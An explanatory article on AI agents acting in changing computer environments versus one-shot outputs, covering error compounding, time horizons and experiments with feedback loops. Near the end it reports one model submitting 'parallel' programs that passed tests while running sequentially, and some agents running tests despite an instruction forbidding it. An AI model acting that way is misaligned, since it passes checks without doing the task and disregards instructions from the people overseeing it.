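# AI agents that act in changing computer environments, compared with systems that produce standalone outputs

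## What separates an output from an action

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use it in two ways. They can ask it for a finished piece of writing, such as an answer or a computer program, and then decide what to do with it. Or they can connect it to a computer that runs part of what it writes as commands and sends back the results, which the model uses to write its next command. A model connected in this way is an AI agent. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which programmers use to write and repair software.

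### An office chore, done two ways

Suppose an office keeps a shared folder with years of monthly spreadsheets and a file called sync.log, where a background program writes a few lines whenever it fails to copy data from one system to another. Disk space is running out, so someone decides to compress every file older than ninety days into an archive and delete the originals.

That person can ask a model for a script. The model writes perhaps twenty lines that find the files last changed more than ninety days ago, pack them with tar (the standard archiving program on Linux) and delete the originals. The script is a standalone output, which is text, code or some other artefact that the model produces in one go, with no chance to see its effects and revise it. A colleague can read the script or try it on a folder of dummy files, and the real folder doesn't change until somebody runs the script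 on it.

The person can instead tell an agent to do it. The agent works in an environment, which here consists of the folder, the disk, the background program, and the people and accounts with access to them. The environment's state is everything that is true of it at one moment. The agent receives only observations of this state, starting with a directory listing of names, sizes and dates. The listing correctly shows that sync.log last changed five months ago, because nothing has gone wrong since. This makes the log look as unused as the old spreadsheets. The background program still has the file open, but the listing doesn't show that part of the state.

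The agent then runs the tar command, which is an action, and gets another observation, perhaps a line of output or an error. The full record of observations and actions in one attempt is the trajectory. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is an ordinary program that sits between the model and the machine. It passes observations to the model, runs the commands the model writes and keeps the history. Strictly speaking, the agent is the model and the scaffold together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, for pairs of model and scaffold because the scaffold can affect the score. In the archive job, the same model is more likely to succeed with a scaffold that lists the folder again before every deletion than with one that does not.

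The copying can fail while the agent is working. If the background program adds two hundred lines to sync.log just after tar has read it, the archive holds the old version, and the new lines are lost when the agent deletes the original. This is an old problem. The GNU tar manual warns that if another process is changing the files, the archive may not match the folder as it stood at any point in time. *logrotate(8)*, the manual page of a Linux tool for archiving old logs, describes an option that copies a log and then empties it, for programs that can't be told to close their log files. Even with this option, some lines may be lost in the very short gap between the two steps.

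The script has the same flaw and would lose the same two hundred lines on the live folder. But a person chooses when to run the script and may know to stop the background program first, while the agent has to discover that program by itself. The agent can, however, check the folder again before it deletes anything, which a script does only if its author thought to include that step.

A checker, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the job went well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the agent's closing message from the outcome. A booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A final-state check inspects the environment after the run and ignores the steps that led there. It covers only what its author chose to inspect. A check that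 confirms that the archive exists, that it contains the right file names and that the originals are gone would pass the run that lost two hundred lines. That loss is a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not ask for.

### Three degrees of exposure

Execution separates an output from an action, since the script and the agent's command might be the same characters. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) use this distinction in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. They exclude chatbots that only give a human instructions to follow, and include systems that write code if an interpreter runs that code on the interface. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) defines coding agents in much the same way, as systems that act on live environments with the privileges of the user or automated process that started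 them. Changing files, processes and configurations is therefore a normal part of their work.

Standalone outputs are easier to retry than actions. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes plain code generation as a stateless function that takes a prompt and returns a completion, with each call independent of the others. A developer can generate a hundred scripts, test them all and keep one that works, and the rest leave no trace. An agent's attempt may take dozens of commands, and it can leave side effects that someone must undo before the next attempt can start from the same place, so people don't have an agent archive a live folder a hundred times and keep the best result.

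The easiest environment for an agent is a static one, which changes only when the agent acts. An example is a private copy of the shared folder on a machine where nothing else is running. The agent gets feedback in this environment, so if tar fails for lack of disk space, it sees the error and can try something else. It also has to work with only a partial view of the environment. Sager and colleagues note that a screenshot may show only the application in the foreground, whereas the state includes every running process. The agent's actions also have lasting effects. If it deletes the wrong file at the third step, the fourth step starts from a folder without that file.

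*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents on desktop computers, describes this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information. The model has a set of states S, observations O, actions A, a reward for success, and a transition function T : S × A → S, which takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state. Nothing else affects the next state, including the time the agent spends deciding, so the agent would find the same folder whether it thought for a second or a week.

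A dynamic environment also changes through events the agent did not cause. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these exogenous events and gives the example of another user claiming a resource after the agent has found it available. It also distinguishes events by how much the agent is told about them. A loud event comes with a notification. A silent event comes without one, so the agent must find it with its own tools. A partial observation reveals some of the change and leaves the agent to investigate the rest. The two hundred new lines in sync.log are a silent event. If the agent had received a "copying failed" message that didn't include where the details were recorded, that would have been a partial observation.

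When outside events can change the environment, the time an agent takes to act matters. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two short algorithms. In the synchronous one, the environment waits until the model has finished reasoning and produced an action, then moves to the next state. In the real-time one, the environment moves on after every fixed interval, applying the model's action if one is ready and otherwise a null action, which means the agent did nothing. An action that was right for what the agent observed can therefore be wrong by the time it runs, and is then called a stale action. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) classifies agents by whether the environment can change between an observation and the action based on it.

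Schneider and colleagues also point out that if the interval is long enough, the real-time algorithm becomes the synchronous one. The boundary between static and dynamic therefore depends on the agent's speed as well as on the environment. A folder that changes about once a day is effectively static for an agent that needs a minute, but much less so for one that needs an afternoon.

Most research has studied static environments. Sager and colleagues found that researchers commonly assume nothing happens between an agent's actions, so agents take screenshots only after acting. In a real application, an email can arrive at any moment. The word "static" can mislead, because surveys define it differently. *OS Agents* (2025), another survey, uses it only for saved copies of web pages on which an agent can take a single step. It calls everything that responds to the agent "interactive", which includes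 a desktop that nothing except the agent ever changes.

For the archive job, the GNU tar manual recommends reading from a snapshot, a frozen copy of the file system at one instant, or suspending every program that can write to the file system. Either method makes a dynamic environment static during the archiving. If an agent has the necessary permissions, this is probably its best option. On a shared folder it often won't have them, and colleagues using the folder may not want to wait.

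### The loop of reasoning, acting and observing

Agents run some form of the loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. Researchers then mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, without interacting with anything outside itself. Other systems had models issue actions without written reasoning. ReAct (for "reason" and "act") lets the model alternate between the two.

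In ReAct's notation, the agent's context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) picks the next action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a thought, does not affect the environment or return an observation. It only adds to the context that the policy uses to choose later actions.

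On the archive job, the loop might start with the agent reading the instruction and the directory listing. It writes a thought that sixty-one files are old enough, but one of them is a log, and programs often keep logs open. Its action is a command that lists which programs have sync.log open, and the observation is the name of a background program. In its next thought, the agent decides that stopping the program would go beyond the instruction, so it leaves the log alone and packs the other sixty files. Tar reports no error, but the agent still compares the contents of the archive with the originals before deleting anything. They match, so it removes the sixty files. A last listing shows sync.log and the recent spreadsheets still in place, and the agent reports what it did and which file it skipped.

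One extra observation saved the log, and a thought prompted the agent to make it. How much such thoughts help models is less certain than the method's popularity suggests. In 2022, Yao and colleagues taught the format to a fixed model, Google's PaLM-540B, using one to six handwritten example trajectories. For factual questions, the examples put a thought before each action. For longer tasks, such as a text-based household game, thoughts were sparse and the model chose when to write one. They reported better results than with actions alone, but also a characteristic failure in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that the gains came from the close resemblance between the example problems and the test problems, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from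 the content of the thoughts. This is a serious objection to the 2022 evidence for written thoughts. It weakens the case for observing much less, because the agent could not have worked out from the first listing that a program had sync.log open.

The notation is limited because an environment that isn't static can change while the agent thinks, even if the thought itself has no effect on it. In the live folder, the background program can write to its log or open a different file while the agent is still composing a sentence about it.

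### From single functions to whole desktops

The tests researchers give models have moved through the same degrees, with a delay. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems. For each one, the model gets a description and writes a standalone Python function, which a few small test programs check. *SWE-bench* (2023) moved to whole repositories, with 2,294 problems drawn from real issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each problem requires the model to edit an existing codebase, often in several files. For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working websites, including a shop and a discussion forum, and wrote 812 tasks for them. Their checkers look at the result, such as whether an order now exists, and accept any route to it. Xie and colleagues followed with 369 tasks on a full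 desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset. Many of these tasks start in the middle of someone's half-finished work. Each of these tests gave the agent more state to deal with, but hardly any of that state changed by itself. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own sites to keep out unpredictable changes of content, which would have made comparisons between systems unfair. That was a sensible choice for ranking models, but it also removed the kind of event that ruins the archive job. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) deliberately put such events back, with environments that change whether or not the agent acts.

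### What the definitions leave open

Experiments, not definitions, can show whether the loop is worth having, since every extra step gives the agent another chance to notice sync.log and another chance to make a mistake. An agent that handles the private copy of the folder perfectly may do much worse on the live one, and researchers need to measure that difference separately. The checker in the example also passed a run that destroyed data. If the checkers behind published scores have similar gaps, those scores are less meaningful than they seem. Outside tests, in a real office, the lost lines may go unnoticed until someone needs them, and recovering them would then depend on having a backup.

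## What formal models predict about long sequences of actions

Simple mathematics shows how an agent's chances of making and noticing mistakes combine over hundreds of commands. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, so it matters which ones hold for real agents.

### The decision process

In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and each action leads to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, so earlier events matter only through their effects on the current state. "Partially observable" means that the agent has a limited view of the state, like the directory listing that didn't show that sync.log was open.

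In OSWorld's version, only the agent's actions change the state. Yang and colleagues' DynaWeave system adds outside events to existing tasks, so they need a larger hidden state, xₜ = (Sₜ, gₜ, zₜ). Sₜ is the environment at step t, together with relevant news from outside it. gₜ is what the task currently requires, which changes if the user writes halfway through that the cut-off should be 120 days instead of 90. zₜ holds a clock, a record of past events and counts of the agent's actions. Without zₜ the process would not be Markov, because an event may be due at a certain time or after a certain command.

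The agent and the environment then take turns:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, oₜ)

(xₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ K(· | xₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". In the first line, the policy π picks an action using the newest observation oₜ and the history hₜ, which contains the instruction and all earlier observations and actions. In the second, the rule K produces the next hidden state and the next observation, including the effects of any outside event. The clock moves forward by a fixed amount for each tool operation, so the agent's reasoning takes no time. This makes runs repeatable, but the model cannot represent an action that becomes outdated because the agent reasoned slowly.

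Most of these terms drop out for a standalone output. The whole script is a single action, and the history contains only the instruction u, so the policy reduces to a ~ π(· | u). No later decision depends on what the script does, so K, the clock and the event record are not needed. The requirements g stay fixed, and the checker evaluates the script itself.

### Multiplying the chances

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then its chance of completing H steps is p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that the chance of success falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

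Long desktop jobs can take hundreds of steps. At 318 steps, an agent with p = 0.99 succeeds about 4% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 about 73% of the time, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. The first agent's chance of success falls below 50% at 69 steps, and the second's at 693. To complete 318 steps 90% of the time, an agent could make only about one error per 3,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

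The formula also applies to a long program that a model writes in one go, since the program fails if any essential line is wrong. But programs are easy to retry. If each attempt succeeds 4% of the time, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one good program about 98% of the time. An agent working on a live folder has to recover from its mistakes within a single attempt.

### Repair and permanent damage

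An agent can recover from errors because it sees the results of its actions. Let r be the probability that it notices and repairs an error before the error does harm. Each step then ruins the task with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the probability of success over H steps is [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^H. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the probability of success over 318 steps is 73%, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none of them. Repairs also take extra steps. If the agent makes about three errors and spends five steps repairing each, this adds roughly 16 steps and lowers the probability of success from 73% to 72%.

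Some errors cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If each step has a probability q of such an error, the chance of success over H steps is at most (1 − q)^H, however well the agent fixes other errors. With q = 0.001, the maximum over 318 steps is 73%.

| Errors per step | What happens to them | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None repaired | 4% |
| 1% | Half repaired | 20% |
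| 1% | 90% repaired | 73% |
| 1% | A tenth permanent, 90% of the rest repaired | 55% |
| 1% | A tenth permanent, all the rest repaired | 73% |
| 0.1% | None repaired | 73% |

By this calculation, making errors reversible raises the success rate. Suppose the scaffold moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and this turns every permanent error into an ordinary one that the agent repairs 90% of the time. Success rises from 55% to 73% without any improvement in the model. But the benefit depends on the agent noticing the error. An agent that believes nobody uses sync.log will compare the archive with its own list of old files and find everything in order. For that error, r is close to zero unless the agent observes something that contradicts its belief.

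### Learning from correct examples

An agent can also become less accurate after an error, a problem researchers studied in robotics and games well before language models became agents. The simplest way to train an agent is behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. The recordings include only situations that experts got into, so a mistake may put the program in a situation its training didn't cover.

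Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Let ε be the learner's chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert meets, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to H²ε. One factor of H arises because the chance of making at least one mistake is at most Hε. The other arises because a mistake can put the learner in situations the expert never met, where it may get every remaining step wrong. With ε = 0.001 and 318 steps, the bound is about 101 wrong steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.3.

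This measures something different from p^H, which treats a task as failed at the first error and so ignores what follows. The bound describes the worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the loss does grow with the square of the length of the sequence.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labelled examples are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The learner therefore gets examples of how to continue after its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier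 methods.

With DAgger, the quadratic term becomes uHε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to H. If the wrong action deletes the only copy of a file, even the expert can't recover, so u may be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the growth quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, which is expensive when the expert is a person.

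*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the older bound suggests. The paper analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is lower when the learner gives a higher probability to what the expert did. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall in reward is at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, where R is the largest total reward for a task, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could learn, and n is the number of recorded trajectories. The number of steps, H, doesn't appear in this formula, so length has no effect on the bound if a task gives a single reward at the end, as a final-state check does. If every step gives a reward, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to length.

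Their proof compares whole trajectories. The chance that the learner and expert disagree at least once is the same on the learner's path as on the expert's, since the two paths are identical until the first disagreement. A close match on the expert's recordings therefore limits how often the learner leaves the expert's path. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error rate per step as given, because Foster and colleagues ask how many recordings a learner needs.

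Their result requires that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Even then, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the sequence's length if the expert's behaviour varies and every step gives a reward. The first condition looks hard to meet in an office. A colleague who knows about the background program will skip sync.log, but a learner could not work out why from the directory listing. Foster and colleagues expect that the instability practitioners see comes from features that current theory describes too coarsely. In their experiments, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but the results for generating text were less clear.

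### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To measure accuracy per turn, they counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

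Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, more than half of its runs would have had no mistakes through turn 68.

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and both the growing length of the history and its content could have contributed. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with fabricated ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed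 nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

In the decision process, the chance of a correct action depends on hₜ, which includes the agent's own earlier errors. The p^H formula does not account for this dependence.

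Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that these models were trained partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The second is that the models' earlier reasoning is removed from the history, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers.

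Other remedies gave mixed results. Telling Gemma3 models to recheck their previous total helped early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well because it needs only the last total for the next sum. On the archive job, removing older turns could also remove the observation that a program has sync.log open. A scaffold that shortens the history therefore needs to keep such observations while dropping failed attempts.

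Reasoning also let models complete far more steps per turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps.

The running total is a very simple environment, since nothing else changes it, no action destroys anything, and there is only one correct path. To see whether real agents behave similarly, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household game) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because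 an agent that repeats a bad search may be copying its own mistake or may be unable to come up with a better one.

### Human minutes in place of steps

Counting steps is an awkward way to measure task length because a step can be a single click or a whole program. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures how long skilled people take. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the task is rather than how long the agent takes, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

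Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by T₅₀, the agent's 50% horizon, so S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀). This is the formula p^H with minutes as steps. The model predicts that an agent can do tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon if it has to succeed 80% of the time, and about a seventieth as long at 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

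People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant rate of failure would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave about 0.4% at twelve hours, whereas the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

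Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) replaces the constant rate with a Weibull distribution, which allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task. The chance of success on a task of length t is S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The rate is constant when k = 1, and a k below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. Every AI agent had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while people had about 0.37. For a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is 0.4% with a constant rate, 9% with k = 0.6, and 22% with k = 0.37. The last figure agrees with the human success rate at twelve hours.

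The flexible Weibull curve predicts lower success on short tasks than a constant failure rate does. With k = 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant rate. The three-second figure is not a reliable estimate, because METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result.

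Estimates of the longest time horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. By May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

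### Unequal steps and linked errors

The risk of failure can fall over the course of a task even if agents don't get better as they go along. If some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, the hard ones cause most of the early failures and the easy ones account for most of the successes at greater lengths. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that difficulty does vary in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run were an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64.

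The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

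Models' performance depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

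Small changes to the assumptions can make p^H a poor estimate of the success rate. If 300 of the 318 steps only list or read files, and the agent can safely repeat them, success depends on the other 18. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent then succeeds 83% of the time, compared with the 4% that p^H gives for all 318 steps. If the agent instead misunderstands one job in a hundred and gets every step of that job wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, and it completes 99% of its 318-step jobs.

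In the archive job, most commands are harmless and the result depends on one deletion. The chance that this deletion is correct also depends on when the agent last looked at the folder. A single step-accuracy figure, measured on a private copy where nothing else is running, does not show how that timing affects the deletion.

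## Experiments comparing one answer with a working loop

The calculations above assume a value for r, the chance that an agent notices and repairs an error. Experiments can measure how much models gain from seeing their results. Researchers give a model a task once without tools, so that its first answer is final, and again with tools to run code, read the output and revise. Most of these experiments use programming tasks in static environments, which lets researchers score both attempts with the same hidden tests.

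### Seventeen engineering programs

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) makes this comparison using finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Each of its 17 tasks is to complete a Python function from a detailed description of the physics and the numerical method. A function passes if its results agree with a reference program's on a fixed set of hidden inputs.

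Fifteen models answered in a single response, and six of them also worked in two scaffolds. Every setting had five trials per task. SimpleAgent, which the researchers built for the study, uses a ReAct-style loop whose only actions are running Python code and submitting. It accepts a submission only if the agent has run code and the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands, a general open-source scaffold, adds a command line, file editing, planning tools, a web browser and subagents, which are copies of the model that take on parts of the job. In either scaffold, an agent could use up to 2 million tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write), 200 iterations and two hours. The agents never saw the reference results, so they had to write their own tests.

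| Model | One response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Averaged over the six models, the success rate rose from 59% to 70% with SimpleAgent and to 63% with OpenHands. With SimpleAgent, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score doubled, while GLM-5.2's rose by about two points. A better model can raise the success rate as much as a loop does. Claude Fable 5.1, which the researchers did not run in either scaffold, solved 87.1% of the tasks with one response per task.

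The loop also made some results worse. Across the 102 model-task pairs, SimpleAgent raised the number of successful trials on 41 and lowered it on 12, while OpenHands raised it on 31 and lowered it on 18. With only five trials per pair, some of these changes are chance, but others have a clear cause. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single responses, then ran out of tokens in all five OpenHands trials without submitting anything. In total, 83 of the 510 OpenHands trials hit a token or time limit, compared with 9 of the 510 SimpleAgent trials. GPT-5.6 Luna also fell from five successes to none on one task with OpenHands, although it finished and submitted every time.

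Hamdi and colleagues then examined the 249 trials in which an agent submitted a program that failed the hidden tests. All of these agents had run their own checks. Language models sorted the failures into categories, so the shares are approximate. In 73% of the trials, the agent's tests left out cases that mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a three-dimensional program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have, such as the symmetry of a matrix. In 28.5%, the program and its tests contained the same mistake. Kimi K3, for example, misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its program and its expected results. For an error like that, r is close to zero however often the agent runs its tests.

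As a remedy, the researchers gave the testing to a second agent. The tester receives the task description and a compiled copy of the program, but not the source code. It keeps its tests from one version to the next, and only it can approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, the pair solved 92.9% of trials. In single responses, Astra had solved 82.4% and Fable 87.1%. With the roles reversed, the pair solved 88.2%, barely more than Fable alone.

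In one of the reversed trials, Fable's first program matched an exact solution almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, found failures, and sent back reports that led Fable to correct two errors. This is a convincing example of what an independent tester can add, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Neither model worked alone in SimpleAgent, so the gain may come partly from being able to run code at all.

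### What the feedback reports

A loop can correct an error only if the error changes something the agent observes. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with scripts for making 212 kinds of object in Blender, a 3D modelling program. When a script failed to run, a loop showed the model its code and the error message, and allowed up to two more tries. The share of scripts that ran rose from about 70% to 97%. Most failures came from calls that didn't match Blender 5.0, the version used, and the error message usually made them easy to fix.

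Gao and colleagues next gave the models complete coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and 10 to 15 minutes to write, run and edit each script. Again, more than 97% of the scripts ran. But where both the single answer and the agent's script worked, the agent's shapes were no closer to the reference. The score for visual similarity from four sides fell by 0.010 on average, and the score for three-dimensional similarity fell by 0.003. The visual score correlated at 0.96 with people's preferences among the models, so a large improvement would probably have raised it.

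The agents were still useful, since a script that crashes produces no object. But they worked from a written description and stopped once Blender had produced a shape. A script can run without errors and still produce a crab whose legs float beside its body. Because this flaw produces no error message, an agent would have to look at the rendered object and judge it correctly to fix the legs.

*ATLAS* (2026) reports a similar split in translating finished programs back into the intermediate language that compilers use. Five rounds of feedback on validity and behaviour raised the share of translations that ran correctly from 57% to 95%, while their textual similarity to the reference stayed at about 51%. The flat similarity score is not a problem here, because two programs can do the same thing with different text.

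Agents can do much better when they get feedback on whether they have reached their goal. In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) submitted programs written by one model to Codeforces, a competition website whose hidden tests return verdicts such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". A second model diagnosed each failure, and the first model then revised its program. GPT-5 solved 39 of 167 problems from a world championship with its first submission, and 85 to 90 after up to three revisions, depending on the second model. Part of this gain comes from having four chances instead of one. Giving the model a memory of earlier attempts added 9 to 11 percentage points compared with revision without it, but this comparison used only 47 problems, too few to rule out chance.

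Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*, also provided information about the goal, through a small sample input with its correct output. They had five models write seven numerical programs, each in an ordinary version and four others that use different frameworks to divide the work among processor cores, for a total of 175 programs. An agent had to build a program (compile its source code) before running it. Of the 108 programs that an agent built at least once, 90 passed the final tests on new and larger inputs, compared with 5 of the 67 that no agent built.

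These rates, 83% and 7%, don't measure the effect of building, because the stronger models also built more often. The three strongest usually built their programs several times, and they wrote 88 of the 95 programs that passed. The two weakest hardly ever built anything. One ran no build commands in 29 of its 35 sessions, and the other typically stopped after reading one file, before writing any code, so it had nothing to compile. The strong models might also have passed many tests without building, since a model that knows when to compile probably writes better code. Measuring the effect would require testing the same model with and without permission to build, which Bantel and colleagues did not do.

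The results also show that an agent can satisfy the feedback without completing the assignment. Seven of one model's supposedly parallel programs passed the tests but did all their work in sequence. Comparing outputs could not expose the problem, because a program that uses one core gives the same numbers as a program that uses sixty-four. Another program, which approximated π, contained a number conversion that failed only at the full problem size, so the agent could not detect the error from the small sample.

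*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) comes closer to the clean comparison, testing the same bug-fixing agents with tests forbidden, limited or unrestricted. The ban was only an instruction, and some agents ran tests anyway, but they got usable results about an eighth as often as the unrestricted agents. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) cites an experiment with commercial agents in which restricting tests changed the share of bugs fixed by only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Agents under such a restriction can still search and read the code, so this is evidence about running tests, not about loops in general. The effect may be small because a project's existing tests had failed to catch the reported bug, so passing them is weak evidence that the bug is gone.

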